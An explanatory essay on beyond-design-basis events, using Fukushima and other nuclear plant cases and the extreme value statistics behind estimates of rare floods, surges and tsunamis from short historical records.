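# Beyond-Design-Basis Events and the Shortness of Historical Records

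## What a design basis is and what a short record can show

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, to about 14 metres above sea level. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a tsunami of about 6 metres. That figure was based on records covering a few centuries, but very large tsunamis occur on that coast about once in a thousand years.

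No structure can resist every conceivable load, so builders of dams, sea walls and nuclear plants must choose, as TEPCO did, how extreme a load to design for. The *design basis* is the set of conditions and events that a facility must withstand without unacceptable harm. Designers and regulators set it when they design or re-license the facility. An *exceedance* occurs when a real load, such as a water level, ground shaking or cold, is greater than the design value. A *beyond-design-basis event* is one more severe than the design basis, or of a kind that the design basis left out.

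The heights quoted for Fukushima measure different things. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Carnegie Endowment, 2012) reports that the licence documents gave a design tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the height of a tsunami that reached the Fukushima coast after a 1960 earthquake off Chile. TEPCO put the seawater intake at 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10. In 2002 it raised the design height to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The 2011 tsunami destroyed the plant's tide gauge, so engineers reconstructed the wave by computer and estimated its height at 13.1 metres just before landfall. As the water moved up the slope, it reached a height of 14 to 15 metres in many places among the buildings. The elevation of the highest ground a tsunami reaches is its *run-up height*, which can be well above the height of the wave at the shore.

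### How engineers choose the load

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines design bases as the functions that each part of a plant must perform and the numerical values chosen as "reference bounds for design". Under the licensing rule behind *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a document from the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, a company applying for a construction permit must propose the design bases, and the regulator then judges them. Regulators do not always examine these proposals closely. When TEPCO raised the design tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi to 5.7 metres on its own initiative, the Japanese regulator did not review the calculation or enter the new height in the licence.

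Engineers can arrive at the load in two ways. In a *deterministic* analysis, they design for the worst event they consider credible, without assigning it a frequency. *Tsunami and Seiche Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations*, a 2025 handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the method for tsunamis. The analyst uses historical, geological and geophysical evidence to find the source that would have the greatest effect at the site, then varies the position, length, depth and slip of the fault to see how much worse the result could be. The result should be at least as severe as any tsunami known from the site's past. General Design Criterion 2 of the American rules, in *10 CFR 50 App A*, similarly starts with the worst natural event reported for the site and its surroundings, then adds a margin because the data are limited.

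In a *probabilistic* analysis, the regulator sets a frequency and the engineer finds the matching load from a hazard curve, which gives, for each size of event, the yearly chance of one at least that large. WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020), from the association of western European nuclear regulators, limits the chance of a natural event exceeding the design value to 1 in 10,000 a year. For earthquakes, the plant must also withstand a ground acceleration of at least a tenth of gravity, however quiet the region.

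Each approach partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A fixed worst case doesn't specify how often nature will exceed it, and it will tend to be too small if analysts draw it from a short record. A probabilistic target makes the frequency explicit, but analysts then have to estimate the frequency of a rare event from data that may contain no example of it. Regulators therefore mix the two. Where analysts cannot calculate the frequency with acceptable certainty, WENRA lets them choose an event if they justify that it gives an equivalent level of safety. This mixture leaves room for dispute. In a review of French reactors, the Austrian environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, objected that France had set its design earthquakes deterministically although WENRA asks for a 1-in-10,000 event. A newer American rule, section 53.510 in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires analysts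 to account for uncertainty in the data, models and methods.

### What a return period means

The *annual exceedance probability* of a water level is the chance that the water rises above it in any one year. The *return period* is one divided by that chance. A level with a 0.1% chance each year has a return period of 1,000 years and is called the 1,000-year *return level*.

The name invites a mistake. People hear "1,000-year flood" and suppose that such floods come a thousand years apart, so that a town which has just had one is safe for a long time. Engineers usually assume that the years are independent and that the chance stays the same from year to year, which they call *stationarity*. On those assumptions the year after a 1,000-year flood carries exactly the same 0.1% chance as the year before it. Over a full thousand years the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.999^1000, or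 about 63%. The chance of none is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A thousand years is only the average spacing over a very long run. (Earthquakes on a single fault may keep somewhat better time, since strain has to build up again after each rupture, but there too the intervals vary.)

Suppose a gauge has been running for 100 years. The chance that its record contains no 1,000-year event is 0.999^100, or 90%, so the designers of a plant on the same coast will most likely find no sign of one. The chance that at least one will occur during the plant's 40 years of operation is still 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%.

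A record without the event still gives some information about how likely the event is. If the true annual chance is p, the probability of n years with no event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For a century with no event, the bound is 3%, so the record rules out only rates above about one in 33 years. The event could still have a return period of 50 years or 1,000 years.

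A century of records without the event does little to distinguish a return period of 10,000 years from one of 1,000 years. The chance of such a century is 99% in the first case and 90.5% in the second, so the evidence favours the longer return period by a factor of only 1.09.

### How long the records are

Analysts draw on three kinds of record, all of them incomplete. The *instrumental record* consists of measurements by gauges and seismometers, the *historical record* of written accounts, and the *geological record* of traces left in sediment or landforms. Even a working instrument can miss the height a designer most needs to know. According to the IAEA, the offshore wave gauge at Fukushima Daiichi could measure no higher than 7.5 metres, and the tsunami went off its scale. Written accounts are limited to inhabited places, and the people who wrote them had no common scale for an event's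 size. Sediments go back much further, but erosion can remove a layer, so a missing layer is weaker evidence that no event occurred than a flat line on a gauge is.

The table applies the 3/n bound to a plausible record length for each kind, on the generous assumption that the record includes every event.

| Kind of record | Length assumed | Highest annual rate still open after a clean record (95% bound) |
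|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 50 years | about 1 in 17 |
| Historical | 400 years | about 1 in 130 |
| Geological | 5,000 years | about 1 in 1,700 |

Regulators require designs to withstand much rarer events than these. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), a study for the British nuclear regulator, compares the targets of several countries. Britain and Russia use an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, and Canada uses the same figure for earthquakes. Germany uses 1 in 100,000 for earthquakes and 1 in 10,000 for floods, but accepts 1 in 1,000 for some wind and snow loads. Finland generally uses 1 in 100,000. The US Department of Energy varies the return period with the facility, from 100 to 25,000 years for floods.

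Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year solely from a record with no such events would take 30,000 years of observation. Thirty thousand years ago the world was in an ice age and the sea was far lower, so no coast has a record that long that reflects its present conditions. WENRA concedes that records are often short relative to calculated return periods, and the IAEA calls the observation periods for tsunamis "generally not sufficient". Analysts compensate by fitting a curve to the smaller events on record and extending it, and by digging for evidence of older ones.

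The gap has shaped the targets themselves. British practice sets the design basis at 1 in 100,000 a year for faults inside a plant, but at 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards. Frazer-Nash Consultancy remarks that it would seem logical to hold natural hazards to the same standard or a stricter one, since a flood or an earthquake can cause several faults at once. The regulator stopped at 1 in 10,000 because extrapolating further from limited data gave results so uncertain that their upper limits might have ruled out building a plant at all. To compensate in part, British analysts use a cautious value at 1 in 10,000, the 84th percentile of their estimates. Frazer-Nash Consultancy suggests that this may be close to an average estimate at 1 in 100,000. It found no stated reason for the figures that the other countries had chosen. Targets such as 1 in 10,000 may therefore reflect the limits of the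 data as much as any judgement of how much risk is tolerable.

### Many sites, many chances

If a plant's design value has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, the chance of at least one exceedance in 40 years is 0.4%. For 100 independent sites running for 40 years, or 4,000 site-years, the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or 33%. If each site faces five unrelated hazards, each with its own 1-in-10,000 design value, the chance rises to 86%.

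Real sites are not independent. The 2011 tsunami, for example, reached four nuclear plants on the same coast. Dependence leaves the average number of exceedances unchanged (0.4 in the example with one hazard) but clusters them, so they happen on fewer occasions and affect more plants each time. It also limits the benefit of pooling records. A hundred independent sites with a century of data each would provide 10,000 site-years, and about ten of those sites would already have had their own 1,000-year event. WENRA allows analysts to use data from regions with similar characteristics for this sort of reason, but a hundred gauges that record the same few storms provide far less information than a hundred independent ones.

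The Carnegie Endowment lists four events besides Fukushima that exceeded a plant's design basis: a storm surge at Blayais in France in December 1999, the Indian Ocean tsunami at the Madras plant in 2004, and earthquakes at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan in 2007 and at North Anna in Virginia in August 2011. That makes five in under twelve years. If 200 sites each had a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an excessive flood and the same chance of an excessive earthquake, we would expect about half an exceedance in that time. The comparison is rough because many of these plants predate the modern targets. Madras also may not belong on the list, since the IAEA reports that the water stayed about 2 metres below the design flood level of a reactor under construction next door. Even without Madras, four exceedances are hard to attribute to bad luck, and a list of known cases may miss others. More likely,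 the true chance of exceedance at many sites was well above 1 in 10,000.

At the four plants other than Fukushima, operators brought every running reactor to a safe cold shutdown. A load above the design value causes an accident only if it also uses up the *margin*, the extra load a structure can bear above that value. The Carnegie Endowment takes the four cases as a sign that margins are probably sufficient for most beyond-design-basis events. WENRA insists on margin because, if a load just above the design value led straight to severe fuel damage, the yearly chance of such damage from that hazard alone would be about 1 in 10,000.

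### Larger events, omitted events and failures below the design value

The events discussed so far were of a foreseen kind but larger than expected. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had considered a tsunami but underestimated its height. The shaking from the earthquake that afternoon also exceeded its design value, reaching 0.56 g against 0.46 g, according to Liu (2025) in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*.

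## Extrapolating to rare extremes with extreme value statistics

To extend a short record to the 10,000-year level, analysts use extreme value theory, which gives a mathematical reason for preferring one family of curves to all others. They must still use the data to choose a curve from that family, and the curves give very different values at 10,000 years.

### From annual maxima to a return level

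In the *block maxima* method, the analyst keeps only the highest reading from each year. A tide gauge that takes hourly readings for 50 years produces about 438,000 numbers, of which the analyst keeps 50. The analyst discards the rest because ordinary tides carry little information about severe storms, and a curve fitted to them may fit the storms badly.

Suppose that F(x) is the chance that a single reading stays below x. If the readings are independent, the chance that the highest of n readings stays below x is F(x)^n. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928 that as n grows, this distribution, once shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three forms, whatever F was to begin with. Boris Gnedenko supplied the exact conditions in 1943. The result does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The three forms bear the names Gumbel, Fréchet and reversed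 Weibull, and one formula, the *generalised extreme value* (GEV) distribution, covers them all:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here G(x) is the chance that a year's highest value stays below x. The location parameter μ sets the centre of the distribution, and the scale parameter σ sets its spread. The shape parameter ξ (xi) governs the upper tail (Patel and Schneider, 2025, *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*). When ξ is zero, the Gumbel case, the chance of ever higher values falls off exponentially. When ξ is positive, it falls off more slowly, as a power of the height, and statisticians call the tail heavy. When ξ is negative, no event can exceed μ − σ/ξ.

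Analysts often fit the three parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed maxima most probable. To get the T-year return level they set G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solve for x:

z_T = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

For ξ = 0 this reduces to μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)), which is very close to μ + σ ln T when T is large.

*Estimate a GEV on the Port Pirie sea-levels data*, a tutorial from the statistical software library OpenTURNS, applies these steps to 65 annual maximum sea levels recorded at Port Pirie, South Australia, from 1923 to 1987. The fitted parameters are μ = 3.87 metres, σ = 0.20 metres and ξ = −0.05, which give a 100-year level of 4.69 metres, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.28 to 5.10 metres.

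Annual maxima leave out useful data, because the second-worst storm of a bad year may exceed the worst storm of a quiet one. The *peaks over threshold* method keeps every event above a high level u. A companion theorem, proved in the 1970s, justifies fitting the *generalised Pareto* distribution, which has the same shape parameter ξ, to the amounts by which these events exceed u. If λ events a year pass the threshold on average, the T-year return level is u + (σ*/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1], where σ* is the scale of the excesses. Because the theory assumes that events are independent, the analyst has to merge the readings from a single storm into one event. The analyst also has to choose the threshold, which can affect the result. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) found that the estimated shape of the rainfall tail varies with both the threshold and the length of the record. The two methods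 agree when data are plentiful. In nearly 13,000 years of simulated rainfall, Patel and Schneider got almost identical levels from them for return periods above about six years.

### What the shape parameter does

The table gives return levels, in metres, for four values of ξ on a hypothetical coast where μ is 3 metres and σ is 1 metre.

| Shape ξ | 10-year | 100-year | 1,000-year | 10,000-year |
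|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 17.9 | 29.5 |

With ξ = 0, each tenfold lengthening of the return period adds about 2.3 metres. With ξ = 0.2, each step is 1.6 times as large as the one before, and the step from 1,000 to 10,000 years adds nearly 12 metres. With ξ = −0.1, the steps shrink, and the water cannot rise above 13 metres.

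The four curves differ by 0.8 metres at the 10-year level and by more than 20 metres at the 10,000-year level. A 50-year record contains, on average, five annual maxima above the 10-year level and one above the 50-year level, so the analyst has to tell the curves apart using only a few storms.

### What 50 years of data show about the shape

The best measurement of how much estimates of ξ vary when records are short comes from rain gauges. In *The battle of extreme value distributions*, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis fitted the GEV to 15,137 records of annual maximum daily rainfall from around the world. Among the records of 40 to 50 years, the estimates of ξ had a standard deviation of 0.141, and 90% of them lay between −0.152 and 0.312, a range that includes every value of ξ in the table.

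Part of the spread reflects real differences between places. To separate it from sampling error, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis cut their longest records into pieces of 10 to 115 years and measured how the spread of the estimates shrank as the pieces grew. They concluded that with unlimited data the standard deviation would be about 0.045. Their fitted formula gives about 0.127 for 50-year records. Since the two parts add as squares, sampling error must contribute a standard deviation of about 0.12, which makes a 95% interval roughly the estimate plus or minus 0.24. If analysts on the example coast estimated ξ at 0.05, the interval would run from −0.19 to 0.29, and their record would be compatible with 10,000-year levels from 9 to 29 metres.

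Other kinds of data give similar or larger errors. For snow loads, *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) reports a median standard error of 0.14 for ξ, against 0.03 for μ and 0.02 for σ. For sea levels on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States, *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (White, Blanton and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.21 for ξ from records of 34 to 43 years. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of record length, so reducing the standard error of ξ from 0.12 to 0.05, where ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.1 would be two standard errors apart, would take nearly 300 years of data.

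Many analysts avoid the problem by setting ξ to zero in advance and fitting a Gumbel curve. *Hapi* (2026), a paper on a flood-forecasting model, describes how GloFAS, a global forecasting system, derives its flood thresholds from Gumbel fits to 44 years of annual maxima. Its 500-year level therefore lies at 11 times the length of the record. A Gumbel fit produces a much narrower confidence interval, but only because it assumes the value of the parameter that matters most. For rainfall, that value is probably too low, which makes extremes look rarer than they are. About 80% of the records in the global survey pointed to a positive ξ, and the average estimate rose from 0.077 in the shortest records to 0.116 in those of more than 120 years, which suggests that short records tend to make the tail look lighter than it is. Merz et al. (2022) argue that heavy tails in river floods surprise flood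 managers, and that those who neglect them underestimate the chance of extremes.

Simulation allows a more direct test because the analyst can know the right answer. Patel and Schneider ran a climate model of a planet covered entirely by ocean. All places at the same latitude there have the same climate, so they could join the simulated weather of many places into one record of 12,896 years. They then cut it into short pieces and fitted a curve to each. With 10-year pieces of mid-latitude rainfall, the typical estimate was too low at every return period above about 10 years. The middle half of the estimates spanned 13.0 mm at the 100-year level and 28.6 mm at the 1,000-year level. Combining many 10-year pieces did not remove the bias, but it mostly vanished once the pieces reached 30 to 50 years, depending on the latitude and on whether the variable was rain or temperature. Even an unbiased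 estimate can be far off in any one case, and a real site has only one record. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (Liu et al., 2025) compared a 36-year temperature record with a 660-year simulation and found that GEV estimates from the short record became very uncertain at long return periods. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) used 1,000-year climate runs and found that, with 20-year segments, sampling errors were about as large as the shifts in return levels as the climate warms.

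Even when errors in the estimated 100-year level average out to zero, they raise the average chance that a wall will be too low. On the example coast with ξ = 0, a wall at the true 100-year level of 7.6 metres has a 1% chance of being too low in any year. If the designer's estimate is a metre too low, the chance rises to 2.7%, and if it is a metre too high, the chance falls to 0.4%. These average about 1.5%, one and a half times the intended chance. Zhao et al. (2024) measured such a bias for river floods in *Frequency Bias Causes Overestimation of Climate Change Impacts*. In their idealised experiment, floods exceeded the estimated 100-year level more than twice as often as they should have when the estimate was based on 50 years of data.

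### Mixed storms and missing events

The theory assumes that all the readings come from one distribution. But on some coasts, ordinary winter storms supply nearly all the annual maxima and a rare tropical cyclone supplies the rest. Suppose that the annual maxima from winter storms follow a Gumbel curve with μ = 3 metres and σ = 0.5 metres, and that a cyclone strikes once a century on average, with an even chance of pushing the water above 7 metres. The true chance of passing 7 metres is then about 1 in 190 a year. A 50-year record has a 60% chance of containing no cyclone, and an analyst who fitted such a record perfectly would put the chance at 1 in 3,000 a year. Tsunami records have the same problem where moderate earthquakes produce most of the recorded waves and a much larger, rarer rupture produces the largest ones.

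Analysts who suspect that a record mixes different kinds of event can fit a separate curve to each kind and combine the curves. The Australian Climate Service does this for wave heights, with one Gumbel curve for tropical cyclones and another for other storms. But splitting a short record leaves fewer events for each curve. Mushtaq et al. (2023), in *Prediction of Extraordinarily High Floods*, note that mixed distributions are considerably uncertain because few large floods are available to fit them.

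A mixture of weather types can also push the estimate too high. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used a machine-learning model of the atmosphere to generate 10,560 years of American weather. This was enough data to find the 1,000-year and 10,000-year daily rainfall by counting, and to compare the counts with fitted curves. GEV curves fitted to the annual maxima gave values that were far too high, especially in the wettest places. The highest rainfall of an ordinary year often comes from a different kind of weather than the rarest extremes do, so including it distorts the fitted tail. When they kept only the 499 wettest days at each location, the curves matched the counts closely. Both methods worked for temperature, whose tail has an upper limit.

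Their remedy needs a lot of data. The 499 wettest days in 10,560 years average about one every 21 years, so a 50-year record would contain two or three of them. An analyst with a real gauge record has to use a lower threshold and accept the bias.

Even without a mixture, a year may be too short a block for the theorem's limit to be a good approximation. The limit applies as the number of readings in a block grows without end, but the typical gauge that Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis studied has about 87 rainy days a year. For one realistic distribution of daily rain, whose maxima should in theory approach a Gumbel curve, they found that the Gumbel still fit the highest of ten million values poorly. *How long should a block be?* (2026) adds that a GEV curve can describe the maxima well at a given block length even when its shape parameter is far from the limiting value. So the ξ that analysts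 estimate from annual maxima may be accurate for the 20-year storm but wrong for the 10,000-year storm.

This may explain conflicting findings about rainfall. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis concluded from gauges that ξ is nearly always positive. In Paciorek and Cooley's simulation, the estimates fell as the threshold rose, and 56% of them were negative at the 499-day threshold. The positive gauge estimates may therefore come partly from thresholds that were too low. The simulation may also have a lighter tail than real rainfall, because it averages rain over cells roughly 100 kilometres across. Gauges can't settle the question because no gauge record is 10,000 years long.

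Large events can also be missing from the sample. A storm may destroy the gauge, or the water may rise beyond its range, as it did in the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi. White and colleagues point out that losing the largest values biases ξ downward, which makes the coast look safer. They left out any year with less than 90% of its hourly readings. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis were less strict with rain, dropping a year's maximum only if at least a third of the year was missing and the value was among the lowest 40% in the record, because a very high reading from an incomplete year is still good evidence. When they tested this rule by deleting values from complete records, it preserved the statistics better than discarding every incomplete year.

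Measurement error can also distort return levels. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026) found that, for earthquake magnitudes, estimates that allowed for the error were higher and had wider intervals at long return periods. Ignoring the error therefore gave lower estimates, although analysts have often assumed that it gives cautious ones.

A short record can also include, by chance, an event much rarer than its length would suggest. A 50-year sample has about a 5% chance of including a 1,000-year flood, and a distribution fitted to that sample will make such floods appear much more common than they are. Abbasian, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Flood frequency sampling error* that these regionally rare floods can cause large errors even in fairly long records. One way to better estimate how rare an event is is to lengthen the record with geological evidence, as Joyse,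 Stein and colleagues do for coastal floods in *Multi-century geological data thins the tail of observationally based extreme sea level*.

### A changing climate

A return level describes the future only if the process behind it stays as it was during the record, and sea-level extremes have already changed. According to *What Was Previously a Once-in-a-Century Storm Surge Now Occurs Every Eight Years* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw, storm surges that once had a return period of 100 years have become about twelve times as frequent. Human influence alone has roughly quadrupled their frequency.

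A modest rise in sea level can make extreme levels much more frequent, because raising a whole Gumbel distribution by a height d multiplies the frequency of any rare level by about e^(d/σ). A rise of half a metre would make the old 100-year level about twelve times as frequent at Port Pirie, where σ is 0.2 metres, but only 1.6 times as frequent on the example coast, where σ is 1 metre. The same rise therefore has the largest effect on coasts where the yearly maximum varies little.

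In a *non-stationary* model, the analyst lets the parameters change with time. White and colleagues found significant upward trends at 19 of their 29 gauges, with a median slope of 4.6 mm a year. They let μ rise linearly, so they had to state each return level for a particular year, and chose 2000. Each added parameter has to be estimated from the same short record, and most analysts keep ξ constant because they cannot estimate even one value of it well. A real trend may also go undetected in a short record. At Port Pirie, for example, there was no evidence of a trend when 65 years of data were tested.

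Analysts use climate models to estimate how fast the sea will rise over the life of a plant, because extending a straight line through past data is not enough. They also have to choose a scenario for future emissions. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026), which deals with wind farms off the French coast, uses a *lifetime design level*, the wave height that has a chosen probability of not being exceeded during a structure's working life. Analysts can find it by multiplying together each year's probability of staying below a given height. This measure suits designers better than a return period, which is harder to interpret when the probability changes from year to year.

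### Borrowing information from elsewhere

Most remedies for a short record bring in information from outside it. In regional pooling, analysts divide each site's floods by its own typical flood and assume that neighbouring sites then share the same ξ. Twenty independent sites with 50 years of records each provide 1,000 site-years for estimating ξ. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis found little real variation in ξ between places, which supports pooling. But White and colleagues estimated ξ at 0.2 to 0.5 along the Gulf Coast and near or slightly below zero north of Cape Hatteras. Defences based on a single ξ for the whole coastline would be too low on the Gulf Coast and too high in the north.

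White and colleagues combined their 29 gauges with 100 sites where a physical ocean model had reconstructed sea levels for the same 43 years. To test the method, they left out each gauge in turn and predicted its 100-year level from the remaining data. Adding the model sites reduced the typical error from 0.72 metres to 0.47 metres, or by 35%. When they left out whole stretches of coast, the reduction was 18%. These figures measure how well the method fills in places without a gauge, but not how close it comes to the true 100-year level, because each prediction was compared with the uncertain curve fitted to that site's own record. The improvement came mainly from better estimates of μ. The error in ξ, which dominates at 10,000 years, fell by only 9%.

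Simulated weather provides far more years of data than observations do. *Constraining extreme storm surges along the European coasts* (2025) uses more than 8,000 simulated years and includes plausible surges that no gauge has recorded. *Pooling seasonal forecast ensembles* (2025) treats archived seasonal forecasts as extra years of weather and reports less uncertainty in the return periods of storm tides. In *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, de Valk and van den Brink (2025) argue that some simulation errors do not affect ξ. A model that makes every storm surge 20% too high, or adds half a metre to each, changes σ and μ but not ξ. They therefore estimate ξ from some 8,000 simulated years and the other two parameters from up to 140 years of tide readings, which are enough to estimate them well. The larger sample cuts the sampling error by a factor of more than seven. Their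 argument fails if the model distorts the strongest storms differently from weaker ones, which is hard to check because the strongest storms have the fewest observations.

Simulating many years can also give false confidence. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a benchmark that reuses 366 storms from 18 years of rainfall to build 100 simulated histories of 1,000 years each. According to the paper, the simulated years do not extend the 18 years of observed climate. If a certain kind of storm did not occur in those 18 years, it will also be missing from all 100,000 simulated years.

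Bayesian analysts express outside knowledge as a *prior*, a range of values for ξ that they consider plausible before looking at the local record. In the snow-load study, an informative prior substantially reduced the uncertainty in ξ. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis offer a correction that works similarly, pulling each local estimate towards the worldwide average of 0.114. For a 50-year record, it changes an estimate of 0.3 to about 0.19 and one of −0.1 to about 0.04. This will improve the estimates on average but make them worse at sites that really are unusual, which cannot be identified from such short local records.

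Another approach is to look for a physical limit. *Probable maximum precipitation*, which engineers use for dams and nuclear plants, has historically meant the greatest depth of rain possible over a given area and duration. American analysts estimate it from a catalogue of the worst observed storms. They move each storm to places where it could plausibly have occurred, raise its moisture to the maximum and adjust for terrain. This method doesn't require ξ, but the result depends on how severe the catalogued storms are and how far analysts judge they can be moved. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies proposed replacing the maximum with a depth that has "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", as Paciorek and Cooley report. If engineers adopt this definition, the supposed upper bound will become another return level, which they will have to estimate with the same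 statistics.

When ξ is negative, the fit itself implies a ceiling, which is even less trustworthy. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) tested such ceilings on artificial data with a true limit of 5. With 100 values per sample, the median fitted ceiling was 4.70, and most were too low. In the worst of 100 trials it was 2.83, which the true distribution exceeds 1.5% of the time. During the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, temperatures exceeded the limits that analysts had fitted to earlier summers. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) found that sharing information between stations raised these limits considerably, but in one such model, temperatures at 10.3% of stations still exceeded the central estimate of the limit.

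### Does a 10,000-year level mean anything?

In 2000, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš argued in two papers, the second titled *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. II*, that half a century of increasingly elaborate mathematics had not improved estimates of very rare floods, and that the fitted curves were probably no better than the ones engineers once extended by eye. The book *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses a rule of thumb that fitting n parameters takes about 10^n independent values, so a reasonable fit of the three-parameter GEV distribution to annual maxima would need around 1,000 years of data.

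Sceptics have a stronger objection than the shortage of data, which is that any extrapolation assumes the tail continues smoothly beyond the largest observed event. De Valk and van den Brink, who defend extrapolation, give the example of waves, which stop growing when they begin to break on shallow water, so a curve fitted to smaller waves no longer applies. A record that ends below such a change contains no trace of it, so goodness-of-fit tests cannot detect it and show only whether the curve fits the observed data. White and colleagues' fits passed such tests at 128 of 129 sites, while the standard errors of ξ at the gauges remained around 0.21.

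A 10,000-year level has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in a given year, and this definition doesn't require conditions to last for 10,000 years. The objection that no coast has stayed the same for that long is therefore weaker.

Defenders of extrapolation point out that a designer who refuses to extrapolate must still choose a height for the wall, and any height carries some chance of failure, calculated or not. An explicit estimate at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. De Valk and van den Brink concede that estimates from measurements alone are highly uncertain, citing an earlier 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.9 metres for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland, but they argue that physics can narrow the choice. There is good evidence that the square of wind speed has a tail with ξ close to zero, and since storm surge is nearly proportional to that square, its tail should behave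 the same way. Paciorek and Cooley's results also support the defenders, because they show that the mathematics works when there are enough data.

Those results give little support to the fit Klemeš had in mind, which uses a few decades of readings from one gauge. Paciorek and Cooley themselves say that it is hard to learn anything relevant about a 1-in-10,000-year event from about a century of data. On this narrower question the sceptics are right, because the 10,000-year level from such a fit depends mostly on the value of ξ, which the record does not determine. An estimate that takes ξ from physics, or from thousands of simulated years, is better supported. Its accuracy depends on whether the physics or the simulation holds for storms that nobody has observed.

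Designing to the middle of a range of uncertain estimates understates the risk. Suppose that the four values of ξ in the table are equally likely, and that a designer builds a sea wall to 12.2 metres, the 10,000-year level for ξ = 0. The annual chance that the sea exceeds that height is 1 in 680 if ξ is really 0.1, and 1 in 185 if it is 0.2. Averaged over all four values, the chance is about 1 in 580, some 17 times the target of 1 in 10,000. Meeting the target on average would require a wall about 22 metres high. This may partly explain why nuclear plants have experienced more exceedances than their nominal targets imply. The British practice of designing to the 84th percentile of the estimates partly corrects the problem.

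## Setting the design tsunami from the largest known earthquakes

Fitting a curve requires a long series of measurements, and hardly any coast has one for large tsunamis. Japanese engineers therefore set design heights deterministically, by calculating the tsunamis that the worst credible earthquakes would produce at the plant. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard procedure, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). The national safety guideline of the time required designers to consider tsunamis but did not specify a method.

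### The steps of the 2002 method

Engineers start from published catalogues of historical tsunamis and select the tsunamis that affected the site most. They also judge how far to trust the recorded heights. Researchers inferred the heights of tsunamis before 1896 from old documents, and the society allowed engineers to discard any heights that seemed too unreliable.

They then reconstruct the earthquake behind each selected tsunami. The model treats the fault as a flat rectangle whose two sides slip past each other by the same distance everywhere. Nine numbers describe it: two for its position, four for its length, width, slip and depth, and three for the angles at which it lies and slips. The size of the earthquake follows from the seismic moment:

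M₀ = μLWD

Here L is the length, W the width, D the slip and μ the stiffness of the rock. The moment magnitude Mw satisfies log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1, with M₀ in newton-metres, so an increase of 1 in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32.

A computer simulation calculates the tsunami that the fault would produce. The slip raises or lowers the sea floor, the water surface above takes the same shape, and the program follows the wave across a map of the sea bed to the shore. To test the model, engineers divide each recorded height by the calculated height at the same place. The geometric mean of these ratios, K, shows whether the calculated heights are too low or too high overall. Their geometric standard deviation, κ (kappa), shows how widely they scatter. The society asks for K between 0.95 and 1.05 and κ below 1.45.

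Those limits allow large errors at a single site. If κ is 1.45 and the ratios follow a log-normal distribution, about one recorded height in six is more than 1.45 times the calculated height, and one in 44 is more than 2.1 times. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers acknowledged that the calculated height has a 50% chance of being too low even when K is exactly 1. It considered scaling up the results to compensate, but had no established way to decide by how much.

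Its solution was to simulate many possible future earthquakes. Engineers divide the sea floor around Japan into source zones and place a *standard fault* in each, at least as large as the fault that reproduces the zone's highest recorded tsunami. They vary the fault's position, depth and angles within reasonable limits, often one standard deviation of past values, and run the simulation for each variant. They vary the most important factors first, then vary the others on the fault that was worst for the site. The highest water level from all the runs becomes the design tsunami, and they add the average high tide to it. They also find the lowest level, because a plant's pumps can lose their supply of seawater when the sea draws back.

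The last step is to compare the design tsunami with historical tsunamis. At the site, the design tsunami must exceed the calculated height of every historical tsunami. Along the neighbouring coast, the highest simulated level at each point must exceed every recorded height.

This was stricter than earlier practice, in which engineers simulated the largest historical tsunami and the worst earthquake on a known submarine fault, without systematically varying them. But it covered only earthquakes. The society left out tsunamis from volcanoes and meteorites because they are infrequent, and assumed that the reconstructed earthquakes already included the effect of any landslides they set off.

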